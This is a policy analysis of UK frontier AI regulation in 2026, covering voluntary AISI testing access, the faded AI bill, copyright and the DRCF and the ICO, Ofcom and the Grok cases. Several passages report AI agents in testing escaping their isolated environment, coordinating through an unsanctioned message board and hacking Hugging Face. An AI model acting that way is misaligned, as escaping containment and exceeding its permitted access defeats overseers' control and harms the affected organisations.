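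This is a good reason to keep technical details out of an act, but a weaker reason to have no act. Parliament can impose a general duty and leave the details to regulations, as it did for health and safety and as ministers propose in their amendment to the cyber bill.

### Developers abroad and defences at home

Narayan told MPs in July that none of the leading companies was incorporated in Britain or trained its models there. This overlooks Google DeepMind, but his broader point holds. Britain cannot send inspectors to a data centre in Texas without permission. It has even less influence over developers in China, whose open models Narayan described as outside Britain's "statutory ambit". When Maynard suggested that Britain could not stop the release of American models, Narayan agreed and said the same of very capable Chinese ones.

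He concluded that Britain should prepare to withstand attacks it cannot prevent. In September he listed £115 million for two new programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other to build a government team for incidents involving AI agents. By October, two pilot schemes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the software of 18 government departments and other participating bodies. Repairing a hospital system makes it harder to attack with any model, whether American or Chinese, open or closed, which no duty on developers in California could do.

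But Narayan's September statement also contains some of the best evidence that defences are not enough. That summer, AI agents being tested had broken out of an isolated environment and reached real systems. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated over several days. Narayan wrote that existing good practice for controlling and monitoring agents would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents. He also wrote that every affected organisation had met its own country's cyber security standards. The failures that mattered were therefore at the organisations running the agents.

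This looks like an argument for putting duties on whoever runs the agents, but not a decisive one for a British law, which would have had trouble reaching a test environment in another country. Technical expertise also does not guarantee good containment. AISI was one of the organisations that had an incident, and it stopped the relevant work, investigated and published its findings.

### How the promised bill faded

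Labour came to power in July 2024 with a manifesto promise of binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a bill would make the companies' voluntary agreements on testing legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length public body. Such a bill would have come close to the compulsory pre-release testing that critics now want.

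On 10 January 2025 the government replied to an inquiry into AI by the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The committee published the reply in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). The government agreed that AI-specific legislation was required, according to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025) by SCL, a society for technology lawyers. The government also said it would shortly consult on binding regulation of the companies developing the most powerful models.

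The government's reply was more cautious about AISI. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, the government would put AISI on a statutory footing to strengthen its role in leading "voluntary collaboration" with developers. This would not in itself give AISI the power to demand models, because a statute can make a body harder for a future minister to abolish without obliging any company to deal with it. When the MPs also asked which models AISI had been unable to access and why, the government answered that many of the details of AISI's work with developers were commercially sensitive.

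Between February 2025 and July 2026, the government went from agreeing that a law was required to asking its critics to show that one would help. On 3 February 2025, in a statement on cyber security that Parallel Parliament (2025) reproduces, ministers were still promising "highly targeted legislation" that would build on companies' pledges at the Seoul summit. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that Kyle had postponed the bill in favour of a broader one that would also deal with copyright. In January 2026 Lloyd told peers that she could not speculate about legislation but that the government was prepared to take further action. In July Narayan said only that putting AISI's access into statute "might be a helpful improvement" at some point.

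Ministers more likely grew cautious about legislating because Britain had more to lose than because the models looked safer, since the evidence of danger had grown over the same period. AISI had built relationships with American companies that no other government outside the United States could match, and Britain plainly depended on those companies. At the July hearing Byrne remarked that the United States had recently delayed British access to some advanced models. Relying on voluntary access also creates an awkward incentive, because the better it works, the riskier replacing it seems. If voluntary access stopped working, ministers would have less influence to restore it.

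The summer's incidents reopened the question under Andy Burnham. In July, OpenAI agents escaped their test limits by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about the incidents on 4 September (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, House of Commons, 2026). She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering new statutory requirements.

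In a statement three days later, Narayan said that ministers would consider strengthening cyber security guidance and a forthcoming statutory code for increasingly autonomous systems, and that no country could address such risks alone. He did not propose a general duty on developers.

Later in the month, the government's tone changed slightly when a spokesperson warned against assuming that existing law would always be sufficient. The spokesperson added that any new measures would rest on evidence and address identified risks, according to Business Quarter. It also reported that OpenAI backed binding British requirements for the few organisations building the most capable models. OpenAI might want gentler requirements than the critics do, but its support makes it hard to argue that the companies would reject every legal duty.

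Byrne wrote to Narayan on 16 September to ask about the government's approach. Narayan (2026) replied a week later that he had not sent cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation, and enclosed an article he had written for the Times. He said the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". That leaves room for a bill, but it is a much weaker commitment than the one the Starmer government made in January 2025.

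### Does copyright law already ban frontier AI?

At Labour's party conference that autumn, Narayan gave another reason for not legislating. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. According to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), he argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build such a system, and that copyright made it "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" using the transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models.

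A shortage of data centres is a poor substitute for a safety law, because it does not ban anything and Narayan is trying to relieve it. He told MPs in July that one of the first things he did as a minister was to negotiate for 100,000 advanced AI chips to come to Britain, though he was not proposing to spend large sums of public money on a British rival to ChatGPT.

The copyright argument is stronger. Training a large language model involves copying enormous amounts of text, much of it under copyright. In Britain a commercial developer generally needs permission to copy such text, and getting it from every author and publisher would be slow and expensive. So a company that trained a frontier model in Britain in the usual way would probably infringe copyright on a large scale.

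John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, nonetheless told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer can lawfully train on material that it owns or has licensed. Using other people's work without permission is unlikely to be a crime, and the usual consequence is that the owners sue. The risk of a copyright suit could discourage a developer from starting a training run. But the owners may settle, sell a licence or never find out, and no public official has to approve the model.

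Copyright also applies mainly to what people do in Britain. Gregor Schmid of the law firm Taylor Wessing pointed Breese to Getty Images' case against Stability AI over the training of its image generator. By the trial, Getty accepted that it had no evidence that the training had taken place in Britain, and it dropped that part of its claim. Stability is a British company, and one of the few that binding safety rules might have covered, according to Sifted's *AI startups stay cool as UK signals ‘binding’ safety requirements* (2024). If copyright law could not be applied to the training of a British company's model, it is unlikely to stop Britain from importing American models.

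Even if Narayan were entirely right about the law, copyright would protect writers and artists rather than the people a dangerous model might harm. Infringement would depend on whether the training data was licensed, not on what the model could do, so a developer that paid every author in full could lawfully train a model that helped criminals break into hospitals. Strict enforcement might also push more training abroad, leaving Britain with even less say over developers it already struggles to reach. Copyright matters a great deal to writers and artists, but it gives ministers little reason to think a safety bill is unnecessary.

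### Inspectors without a right of entry

Narayan gave a more careful account of his approach in a speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. He said that Parliament's laws to protect children in the mills had achieved little until 1833, when the government created a factory inspectorate, at first with four inspectors for thousands of mills. He concluded that protecting people takes expert institutions as well as laws.

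The history supports him up to a point, since the earlier laws had no inspectors, and a legal duty that nobody has the skill to enforce achieves little. But the act that created the inspectors also let them enter mills and make rules. For frontier AI, the state has something like inspectors but not the laws. If the four mill inspectors had needed each owner's permission to enter, they would probably have spent most of their time in the better mills.

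Narayan did promise to legislate wherever necessary. *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that he also warned that a major cyber-attack on Britain, like one that had recently hit Australian healthcare, was "likely, if not inevitable". Most of the measures he announced that day increased what the government itself could do, including more AI-assisted repairs to public systems and plans for responding when agents cause serious harm. Ministers would also consider how the cyber bill could help to identify near misses, and they tabled their amendment a week later.

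He also said that the government would explore how British expertise in computer hardware could help outsiders verify what developers say about their systems. In principle, hardware might record how much computing a company had used to train a model, which could eventually let a regulator in another country check the company's claims. Someone would still have to persuade or oblige companies to use the equipment.

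### A compact for the G20

By 30 November Burnham was using stronger language than his AI minister. He told MPs that day that companies had themselves been saying somebody needed to intervene, and he set out the four principles on human control, openness, independent verification and beneficial use. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office called these principles guardrails and said he wanted urgent international agreement on them. Burnham hopes to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes both the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety.

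Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and other countries will be able to draw on its expertise. He asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation of their models. The Budget had put another £500 million into AI-powered cyber defences, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

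The G20 is a sensible place to pursue common standards, because nearly all frontier developers have their headquarters in its member countries. A company might leave the British market to avoid an unwelcome rule, but it would find it harder to leave the United States, the European Union, Japan and India at once. Common standards would also save developers from repeating similar tests for every government.

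A G20 agreement does not bind a company, or even a government, in the way a statute does. If leaders agreed that independent experts must be able to check developers' work, each country would still have to decide how to make its own developers comply. An agreement could answer the objection to Britain acting alone, but Britain could well still have to pass the kind of law that ministers are now reluctant to introduce.

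### Reynolds rules out compulsory testing

On 6 December, less than a week after Burnham's announcement, business secretary Jonathan Reynolds told the BBC that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) quoted him as saying that Britain might pass such a law and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Reynolds also said that no single country could pass such a law on its own. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reported his complaint that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear.

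Few of the government's critics think that it is. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had proposed an international convention alongside domestic law. Reynolds's worry about losing access to American models is much more serious. Banks, hospitals and the government's cyber defenders use these models, and losing the best ones could leave Britain less secure as well as poorer.

Reynolds and his officials seem to have been talking about different kinds of access, though. He worried that people in Britain would lose the use of the models. Officials fear that a new regulator could lead to AISI losing early access to them, Constantin wrote, citing the Guardian. A company could stop giving AISI models before release and still sell to British customers. A well-drafted law could forbid that, so the officials' fear is strongest if Parliament creates a regulator without giving anyone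 a right to test. Reynolds had most reason to worry about a law so burdensome that a developer would rather give up its British customers than comply.

Byrne replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Parliament has that legal power, and Britain regularly sets conditions for foreign cars and medicines. But Byrne and Reynolds are both making predictions about whether the companies would accept such conditions.

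Reynolds also said that having rules with nobody to regulate would be as bad as having all the players and no rules. The comparison helps the government less than he may have intended, because Britain has most of the players and no binding rules on the general safety of frontier models. If the two situations are equally bad, ministers have reason to seek modest duties that the companies would tolerate, as well as to keep negotiating abroad.

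### Can verification be voluntary?

Burnham's third principle is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Reynolds refused to require independent tests before release. The two positions are compatible in a narrow sense, because experts can also check by inspecting a company's procedures and records. Parliament could make these inspections compulsory and leave pre-release testing to voluntary agreement.

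Reynolds's reason for refusing applies to inspection too. A company willing to lend AISI a model for a fortnight might object more strongly to outsiders reading its internal records. If the risk of losing access rules out compulsory tests, it would seem to rule out any other duty that companies disliked as much.

Ministers could instead say that verification should become compulsory once enough countries agree. This is probably the best way to reconcile the two statements, and it fits what Reynolds said about acting alone. However, verification would remain voluntary until then, and the 2027 presidency is a long way off given the pace Burnham described. He warned that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which it could build its successors without human control. Several generations of models could appear before leaders sign any agreement in Manchester.

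Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reported that Burnham retained the option of introducing protections before the international talks finish. That is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's view that a British testing law would be counter-productive, unless Burnham has some other protection in mind. Reynolds does not run AI policy, so his interview may not reflect the government's final position.

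The day before the interview, Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), told a conference in Doha that developers should let independent researchers examine advanced models, including open-weight ones, before commercial release. She wanted this to become an established requirement, as safety assessment is for aircraft and medicines. She also contrasted worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion a year with AISI's £80 million, Business Quarter reported. The gap suggests that AISI could not check everything even if every company agreed to be checked.

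Metreweli did not directly contradict Reynolds, because a requirement need not be a British statute. But if a developer can decline an independent check without consequence, the check is least likely to happen when the developer expects an embarrassing result. Governments can still learn a good deal about cooperative companies through voluntary verification, but the public won't have the assurance that Burnham's principle describes, at least until companies face consequences for refusing.

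The government does not appear to have replied formally to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report, published on 18 November. Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee, so a reply is due in mid-January 2027. The committee asked for a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. Ministers will have to say in that strategy whether they intend to require independent verification or only encourage it.

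## What the regulators and their cooperation forum say

Ministers want regulators who know their sectors to oversee AI, so it matters what those regulators think their powers cover. Their public statements are mostly about organisations that use AI. The ICO says it can act wherever someone processes personal data, including when a developer trains a model. Ofcom says it has no powers over the models used by the services it regulates. None of the DRCF's four members appears to have asked for a general power over the safety of frontier models, and the forum does not appear to have taken a position on whether anyone should have one.

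### A forum without powers of its own

The CMA, the ICO and Ofcom set up the DRCF in the summer of 2020, and the FCA became a full member the following April. The DRCF's *Terms of Reference* (2022) make the forum voluntary and require its members' chief executives to agree unanimously on its plans and budget. Their joint decisions "cannot direct or compel" any member, and a regulator can leave by giving notice. Ofcom could therefore use the forum to argue that the CMA should investigate a developer, but could not require the CMA to do so.

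The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) is not a legal entity, so its four member regulators treat each response to its public calls for evidence as if it were addressed to all of them. The DRCF presents its lack of a statutory remit as an advantage that lets members respond quickly to new technology.

AISI cannot join the forum because members must be independent public bodies with statutory powers to regulate digital services, and AISI is part of the government and has no such powers. William Malcolm of the ICO told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026 that the forum and AISI had a strong relationship and regular conversations. At the same hearing, Andrew Breeze, Ofcom's director for online safety technology policy, said that Ofcom also worked with AISI directly and found this very helpful because Ofcom has no powers over "that upstream layer". For example, AISI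 might tell Ofcom that a new model is unusually good at writing fraudulent messages. Ofcom could then take this into account when supervising online services, but it could not order the developer to retrain the model.

Breeze said the DRCF's main activities were sharing knowledge, helping businesses understand their obligations, and bringing people together. Its pilot AI and Digital Hub gave innovators free informal advice from all four regulators and, according to Burges Salmon, assisted 17 organisations. The DRCF followed it with a Thematic Innovation Hub, whose first subject was AI agents. Such advice can save a small company from asking four regulators the same question, but it only reaches companies that want it. In its workplan for 2026/27, the DRCF (2026) added research into consumers' attitudes to AI risks, a review of the regulatory measures for managing those risks, and a Research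 Lab to coordinate the members' research.

In 2021 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee called the forum "a small step" and worried that it lacked robust systems for coordinating the regulators' objectives and settling conflicts between them, according to the IET's *Peers call for major revamp to digital regulation in fast changing sector*. The forum's chief executive, Kate Jones, and witnesses from all four members gave evidence in October 2023 to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence* (2023) inquiry.

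The DRCF has asked the government to consider changing the law, but only to help regulators work together. *DRCF submits response on the future of the digital regulatory landscape*, a news item from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes an early submission in which the forum suggested measures to support information sharing and wanted cooperation written into the statutory framework for digital services. These changes could have helped one regulator pass evidence about a developer to another, but would not have given either more power over the developer.

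### AI agents and the problem of many hands

The four regulators gave their fullest joint account of AI supply chains in the DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a foresight paper that they said did not represent their policy. They agreed that existing law applies to AI agents, and gave the example of a large retailer whose automated assistant recommends products, arranges deliveries and gives refunds. The ICO might ask how the assistant uses customers' personal data, and the FCA might become involved if the assistant recommends insurance. If the assistant searches other retailers' websites, it might count as a search service under the Online Safety Act, which Ofcom enforces. The CMA might act if the assistant treats customers unfairly over refunds or colludes with competitors on prices.

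This example shows how much law already applies to one AI product. But the regulators would direct nearly all their questions to the retailer, and the example does not mention the company that trained the underlying model.

The DRCF considered developers when it discussed the "many hands problem", in which accountability is split between the company that provides a model, the one that builds a system with it and the one that deploys the system. It suggested that model providers may build basic tools for monitoring, logging and emergency shutdown, which system providers may then adapt to particular risks, and that deployers may supervise the system in operation. This division of labour is sensible, but the DRCF was describing what companies might do, not what a regulator could require. If a developer left out the emergency shutdown, the main options for a retailer deploying the system would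 be to build its own or find another supplier.

Some respondents to the DRCF's call for views asked regulators to consider the responsibilities of companies that develop the underlying models and agents, including responsibility for fraud. Several thought regulators should require firms to check the components of their AI supply chains and how risks spread through them. The DRCF's paper reported these requests but set no policy, so it did not commit any regulator to acting on them.

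The DRCF described a recent cyber-attack in which a group used AI agents for 80 to 90% of the work. It advised organisations to consider how much access they give their own agents and to monitor for malicious ones. This advice would help an organisation such as a hospital, but attackers would not follow it, and the DRCF did not say what the developer of the model they used should have done.

The regulators limited the paper to risks they were "mandated and best placed to address", and left out broader societal concerns as beyond their remits. It is reasonable for public bodies to spend their money on the jobs Parliament gave them, but a study limited to those jobs is unlikely to identify dangers that fall outside them. The DRCF's horizon-scanning team might otherwise be well placed to find those dangers.

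In June 2026, the DRCF's *Consumer interest and AI* (2026) invited views on who should be accountable when AI causes harm, naming consumers, developers, other firms and regulators as possibilities. It also asked whether regulators should impose strict liability, which would make a company pay for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Both questions directly concern developers, but the DRCF did not suggest answers.

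The same document listed AI "gaining capabilities or influence that outpace our ability to control" it among the risks that consumers might tolerate in exchange for benefits. This seems to be the closest the DRCF has come to mentioning the dangers that worry critics of frontier AI. But consumer tolerance is a poor guide to those dangers. A shopper can accept the risk that an agent books the wrong hotel because she will bear most of the consequences, but that doesn't entitle her to accept a loss of control over AI on behalf of people who never use it.

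### "Existing law already applies"

All four members say that their existing law covers AI, but they mean rather different things by it.

The FCA's position has changed little since ministers asked regulators to publish their AI plans in 2024. Its update that April explained how existing rules applied to financial firms' use of AI. It still has no AI-specific requirements and relies on broader rules such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for their customers. Charlotte Clark of the FCA defended this approach at an event in Parliament in June 2026, according to the DRCF's *Maximising Consumer Interests in AI* (2026). Under this approach, the FCA can ask the bank in Leeds whether its chatbot gives borrowers information they can understand, and the bank has to answer. Financial regulators' powers over the banks' technology suppliers are a separate matter. The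 FCA is also considering how to prepare for customers who let AI agents make payments for them.

The CMA says consumer law applies whether a person or an AI system makes a decision. At the same event, Karen Croxson, its chief data, technology and insight officer, said businesses remained responsible for what their AI agents say and do. The CMA has paid more attention to developers than the FCA, partly through its reviews of foundation models. Under the digital markets regime, it can also impose requirements on technology firms with substantial and entrenched market power. Some of these powers could bind a frontier developer, but a company could compete fairly and describe its product honestly while selling a model that is dangerously good at hacking.

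The ICO claims the widest remit. Malcolm told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that this remit extends from model training to the apps on a customer's phone, wherever personal data is involved, and that the ICO has the powers it needs to deal with harms from the use of such data. He thought data protection law had lasted well because its principles do not depend on any particular technology.

He also acknowledged some difficulties. People have a right to have their data deleted in some circumstances, but developers cannot simply delete what a trained model has learned, so they may have to use filters or other safeguards to uphold that right. With agents, it can be hard to tell where in the supply chain a decision happens, or even whether it happens in Britain.

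The Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti asked whether any of the regulators at the hearing could approve or refuse a new AI product before launch. The ICO is the regulator with the clearest claim over the training of models, but Malcolm said it had "no veto as such", although organisations had to consult it about higher-risk processing of personal data.

### Requests for money and information

The most direct request at the February hearing was for money, from a regulator outside the DRCF, the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said its budget had been frozen at £17.1 million since 2012, apart from a small increase expected in the coming year. She put the resulting cut at 35% over ten years. The commission already had strong powers to gather evidence about AI systems that appeared to discriminate, but it lacked the staff and money to use them more often. The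 government had promised to talk to regulators about their future needs before the spending review, but Stephenson said it had not done so with her commission.

Ofcom and the ICO were more comfortable with their resources. Breeze said Ofcom employed about 100 technology experts and about 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, and that it had the resources to deal with fast-moving products. Malcolm said the ICO could always do more with more money but worked within its budget.

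The Data (Use and Access) Act was also about to give the ICO powers to compel witnesses and to require a company to pay for a technical report by a third party. Malcolm said such reports would help the ICO examine how companies build and test their models, including whether they had dealt with bias.

A report requested by the ICO comes closer to the independent verification critics want than anything else the regulators described at the hearing, because the company would have to pay for an outsider to examine its work. The ICO would still need a data protection reason to request one. Bias in how a model handles people's data might qualify, but the model's ability to help someone design a virus probably would not.

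Malcolm also said the ICO was working with the government on its sandbox, a scheme in which companies develop products with the regulator's advice, and on whether regulators should have powers to allow more flexibility for experiments. Such powers might help a start-up try out a new product, but they would not help a regulator make a reluctant developer test one.

### What the regulators leave to Parliament

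When the committee's chair asked whether some harms might not be covered by any regulator, Breeze said that none came to mind immediately, given the breadth of the other two regulators' remits. But later answers at the same hearing identified several gaps. Ofcom had no power over the upstream layer, and Breeze said that some AI chatbots and image generators were not clearly covered by the Online Safety Act. The act covers services on which users share content with each other, search services and pornography providers, so a private conversation with a chatbot may fall outside it.

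Breeze also said that Ofcom could not regulate legal disinformation unless the act's protections for children covered it, and that he knew of no other British organisation that could. Parliament had deliberately left such content out of the act, and Breeze did not ask MPs to reverse that choice. Malcolm similarly accepted that there were "open questions around foundation models" and said that the government and others were considering them.

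Ofcom and the Equality and Human Rights Commission were similarly cautious about a new AI regulator. Chakrabarti had compared AI to medicines, which have their own regulator even though they also raise questions of privacy and human rights. Breeze replied that it depended on whether AI was more like medicines or more like electricity, which governments mostly regulate through the sectors that use it. Stephenson thought the government should first fund existing regulators properly. Breeze said only that if there were a coordinating body, Ofcom would want it to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise. Computer Weekly overstated the regulators' position when it reported that they favoured such a body over a single regulator.

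None of the three witnesses asked for the power to obtain, test or halt a frontier model. This is weak evidence about whether anyone should have that power, because regulators usually leave it to Parliament to decide their remit, and an Ofcom official would have little reason to ask for responsibility for biological weapons. The witnesses' answers are good evidence of what their own regulators can do now.

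### Can coordination fill the gaps?

The regulators' best argument for the present system is that it avoids duplicate rules, because they apply general laws and coordinate with each other. The retailer with the automated assistant may already have to satisfy four regulators. A broad AI statute could add a fifth, with its own largely overlapping risk assessment. In its workplan for 2025/26, the DRCF promised to explain how different regulations interact and to simplify compliance. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a ministerial written answer from January 2026, Narayan (2026) also called collaboration between regulators key to an effective framework and cited the DRCF as an example.

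Coordination works well when regulators have powers over different parts of the same problem. At the time of the February hearing, Ofcom was investigating the social media company X over its AI chatbot, Grok, including whether X had taken proper account of people's privacy. Ofcom and the ICO were working together, which should reduce the risk that they duplicate work or reach conflicting conclusions.

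But regulators can combine only the powers they have. If none of the DRCF's four members can order a developer to hand over an unreleased model for safety testing, they cannot do it together either. Suppose a criminal uses a frontier model to steal patients' records from a hospital. The ICO could investigate whether the hospital had protected the records, and Ofcom could act if the criminal advertised them on a service it regulates. Even if both did their jobs well and shared everything they learned, there might still be no regulator with the power to make the developer fix the model.

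Duplication is also less of a worry when the proposed duty is narrow. A safety law for a handful of frontier developers would not add to the retailer's paperwork. It would overlap with data protection law when developers trained models on personal data, so a new regulator would have to coordinate with the ICO. The DRCF's membership rules would let the new regulator join if it was independent, had statutory powers over digital services that overlapped significantly with those of existing members, and won their unanimous agreement.

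The Joint Committee on Human Rights heard the regulators' case but still wanted to change the system. Its September report listed fragmented regulation among the problems with existing protections. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, called for legislation covering the entire AI supply chain and a single regulator able to set policy, monitor performance and enforce the rules. A single regulator would make it easier to know whom to complain to, but it would need new powers over developers, because merging the four regulators' existing powers would not close the gap.

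## What existing law can require of a model developer

British regulators have power over a frontier developer only where a particular law applies because the company handles personal data, runs a certain type of online service, sells or competes in a market, or makes something with a medical purpose. Developing a dangerous model does not by itself bring a company under any of these laws.

Suppose the Californian company that supplies the bank in Leeds releases a new model that is very good at breaking into computers. Software firms pay to connect their programs to the model, members of the public use it as a chatbot, and the bank uses it in the software that answers borrowers' questions. Soon afterwards, a criminal opens an account and uses the model to break into a hospital's network.

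### Personal data, from training to use

Data protection law covers more of a model's development than any other existing law. The UK GDPR and the Data Protection Act 2018 apply when an organisation processes personal data, which means doing almost anything with information about an identifiable living person, including collecting and storing it. The text and images used to train a frontier model contain information about millions of people, so a developer is usually processing personal data long before it has a product to sell. In its 2024 consultation on generative AI, the ICO rejected the idea that collecting personal data only incidentally doesn't count as processing it.

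The developer then needs a lawful basis for using the data. For material scraped from the web, the ICO concluded that the only basis likely to be available was "legitimate interests". The developer must have a legitimate purpose, need the data to achieve it, and show that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. The ICO thought many developers would struggle with the last requirement unless they became more open, because people cannot object to a use of their data that they know nothing about.

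The ICO assigns responsibility along the supply chain according to who actually decides why and how to use the data, whatever the contract calls them. A company that makes those decisions is a controller and owes most of the duties, while a processor acts on someone else's instructions and owes fewer. The Californian company is clearly the controller when it trains the model. The bank is a controller when it uses the model to talk to borrowers, but the developer has already decided much of how the model handles what borrowers type. The ICO therefore thought that developers and deployers might often be joint controllers for some of the processing, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid responsibility by calling itself the bank's processor.

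The ICO has sometimes started with the company that offers the product to the public. In October 2023 it issued a preliminary enforcement notice to Snap, rather than OpenAI, over My AI, a chatbot that Snap had built with OpenAI's technology. The ICO thought Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users' privacy, particularly children's. It closed the case in May 2024, after Snap had carried out a fuller assessment.

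The ICO can demand information, inspect how a company handles data, and order it to change or stop what it is doing. For the most serious breaches, it can fine the company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the Californian company had a turnover of £20 billion, the maximum fine would be £800 million.

An ICO order to stop processing personal data could be more damaging than a fine, because a public chatbot can hardly operate without handling its users' data. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority used a similar power, under the European law from which Britain's derives, to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks while it made changes. The ICO has generally been gentler. In June 2024 Meta paused its plans to train AI on British users' posts after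 the ICO raised concerns. Meta resumed the plans in September with a simpler way for people to object, and the ICO said it had not approved them.

The law can apply to a company with no office in Britain if the company offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour there. Selling a chatbot to the British public clearly meets the first condition. It is less certain that the law covers training a model in California before anyone in Britain can use it, though a developer with a London office may be covered because of that office.

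Enforcing the law abroad can take years. In May 2022 the ICO fined Clearview AI, an American company that had built a facial recognition database from photographs it found online, about £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023 because it thought the company's work for foreign police forces put it outside the scope of UK data protection law. A higher tribunal disagreed in October 2025. By then the two sides had spent more than three years arguing mainly about whether the ICO had the power to act.

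The ICO could therefore ask the Californian company a great deal about its training data, its chatbot users and the bank's borrowers, but it has little say over how good the model is at hacking. The duty to consult the ICO about higher-risk processing is the nearest data protection law comes to a check before release. The company first carries out its own impact assessment and must consult only if it finds a high risk that it cannot reduce. The assessment covers the company's use of personal data and does not extend to how a criminal could use the model.

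After the attack, the ICO might question the developer as well as the hospital if the stolen records had passed through the developer's servers. Holding the developer responsible for the break-in would be a much more ambitious use of the law.

### Why the type of chatbot matters

Breeze of Ofcom told MPs and peers that the Online Safety Act 2023 does not clearly cover every chatbot. Ofcom (2026) explained in a February statement that the act does not regulate a chatbot at all if it does not let users interact with each other, does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornography.

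Even when a chatbot falls within the act, some of what it produces may not. Suppose the Californian company's chatbot searches the web and leads a user to a page selling stolen bank details. The page is search content, so the company has duties to reduce the risk of users finding such material. If the chatbot instead writes a program for breaking into the hospital, using only what it learned in training, the answer is generally outside the act unless users can share it with each other on the service. The program is a much greater threat to the hospital, but the act was written for material that people post or find.

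The paid interface and the bank's software would usually fall outside the act, because neither a programmer connecting to the model nor a borrower asking about a missed payment is sharing posts with other users. Ofcom could become involved if one of the software firms used the interface to add a chatbot to a social network, but its main questions would be for the social network.

Ofcom has strong powers over the services it regulates. Companies must answer its formal requests for information accurately and on time, and it can require them to run a test while officials watch remotely. It can impose fines of £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a service, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom said in the same statement that the law sets a high bar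 for blocking and that it was unlikely to seek such an order routinely, given the effect on freedom of expression.

The act applies to foreign services that have sufficient links with Britain, such as a significant number of British users. A court can order British internet providers to block a service even if its owner has no staff or assets in the country, so Ofcom can act against a company that ignores its fines. But a block, like any other British order, would not stop a criminal abroad.

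### Grok and the limits of two laws

The clearest recent test of these laws concerns Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI. People could use Grok directly or through an account on X, a social network under the same ownership. In early January 2026 there were widespread reports that people were using Grok to make sexual images of real people, including children, and sharing them on X.

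Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. Users share content on X, so Ofcom could ask whether the company had assessed the risk of illegal images spreading, taken steps to prevent it and removed them quickly. On 3 February Ofcom announced that it could not investigate how the standalone version of Grok created illegal images. Grok might produce the same image on X or in the standalone version, but the duties on illegal content applied only where users could share it with each other.

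xAI was not entirely beyond Ofcom's reach. Ofcom was still demanding answers from the company and considering whether to investigate its age checks, because services that publish pornography must keep children out. It has used the same rule against a smaller company. GRC Report's *Ofcom Turns Up the Heat on AI & Platform Safety* describes an investigation into Novi, which runs a chatbot that plays the part of a companion. But an age check doesn't change what a model can do for an adult.

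Ofcom also did its own testing. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, it announced on 17 February that its researchers would use Ofcom's accounts and devices to audit how X and Grok behaved. Unlike AISI's pre-release testing, this doesn't depend on the company's cooperation. However, the researchers could examine only a product that was already public, and only with its safeguards in place.

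Ofcom had narrowed the case by October, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). It had found that, in certain conditions, accounts without a verified age could see pornography on X that was supposed to be restricted to adults. X fixed the problem as soon as Ofcom raised it, and Ofcom set aside most of its questions about the protection of children to concentrate on illegal content. The fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok, but X's response shows that a regulator with clear powers can sometimes get a problem fixed quickly without issuing an order or a fine.

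The investigation into illegal content has been much slower. By 14 October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had issued no provisional finding and said it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year. The case was still open in early December. Ofcom must gather evidence and give the company a full opportunity to respond, so the delay isn't necessarily its fault. But a model developer may well have replaced the model under investigation before the regulator reaches a decision.

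The ICO could go further up the supply chain. On 3 February, ICO (2026) announced formal investigations into X's operating company and X.AI LLC, Grok's developer. The investigations cover whether the companies used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they had appropriate safeguards in place. RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X’s data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that this includes safeguards in Grok's design as well as its deployment. The ICO does not appear to have announced any findings since.

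The investigation into xAI could set an important precedent. If the ICO decides that xAI broke the law by leaving out safeguards against misuse of people's images, other developers will have a legal reason to build such safeguards into their models. This would be a safety duty, but it would apply only where somebody's personal data is used. It would cover a fake photograph of a woman, for example, but might not cover a program that exploits a fault in a hospital's server, since the program may contain no personal data.

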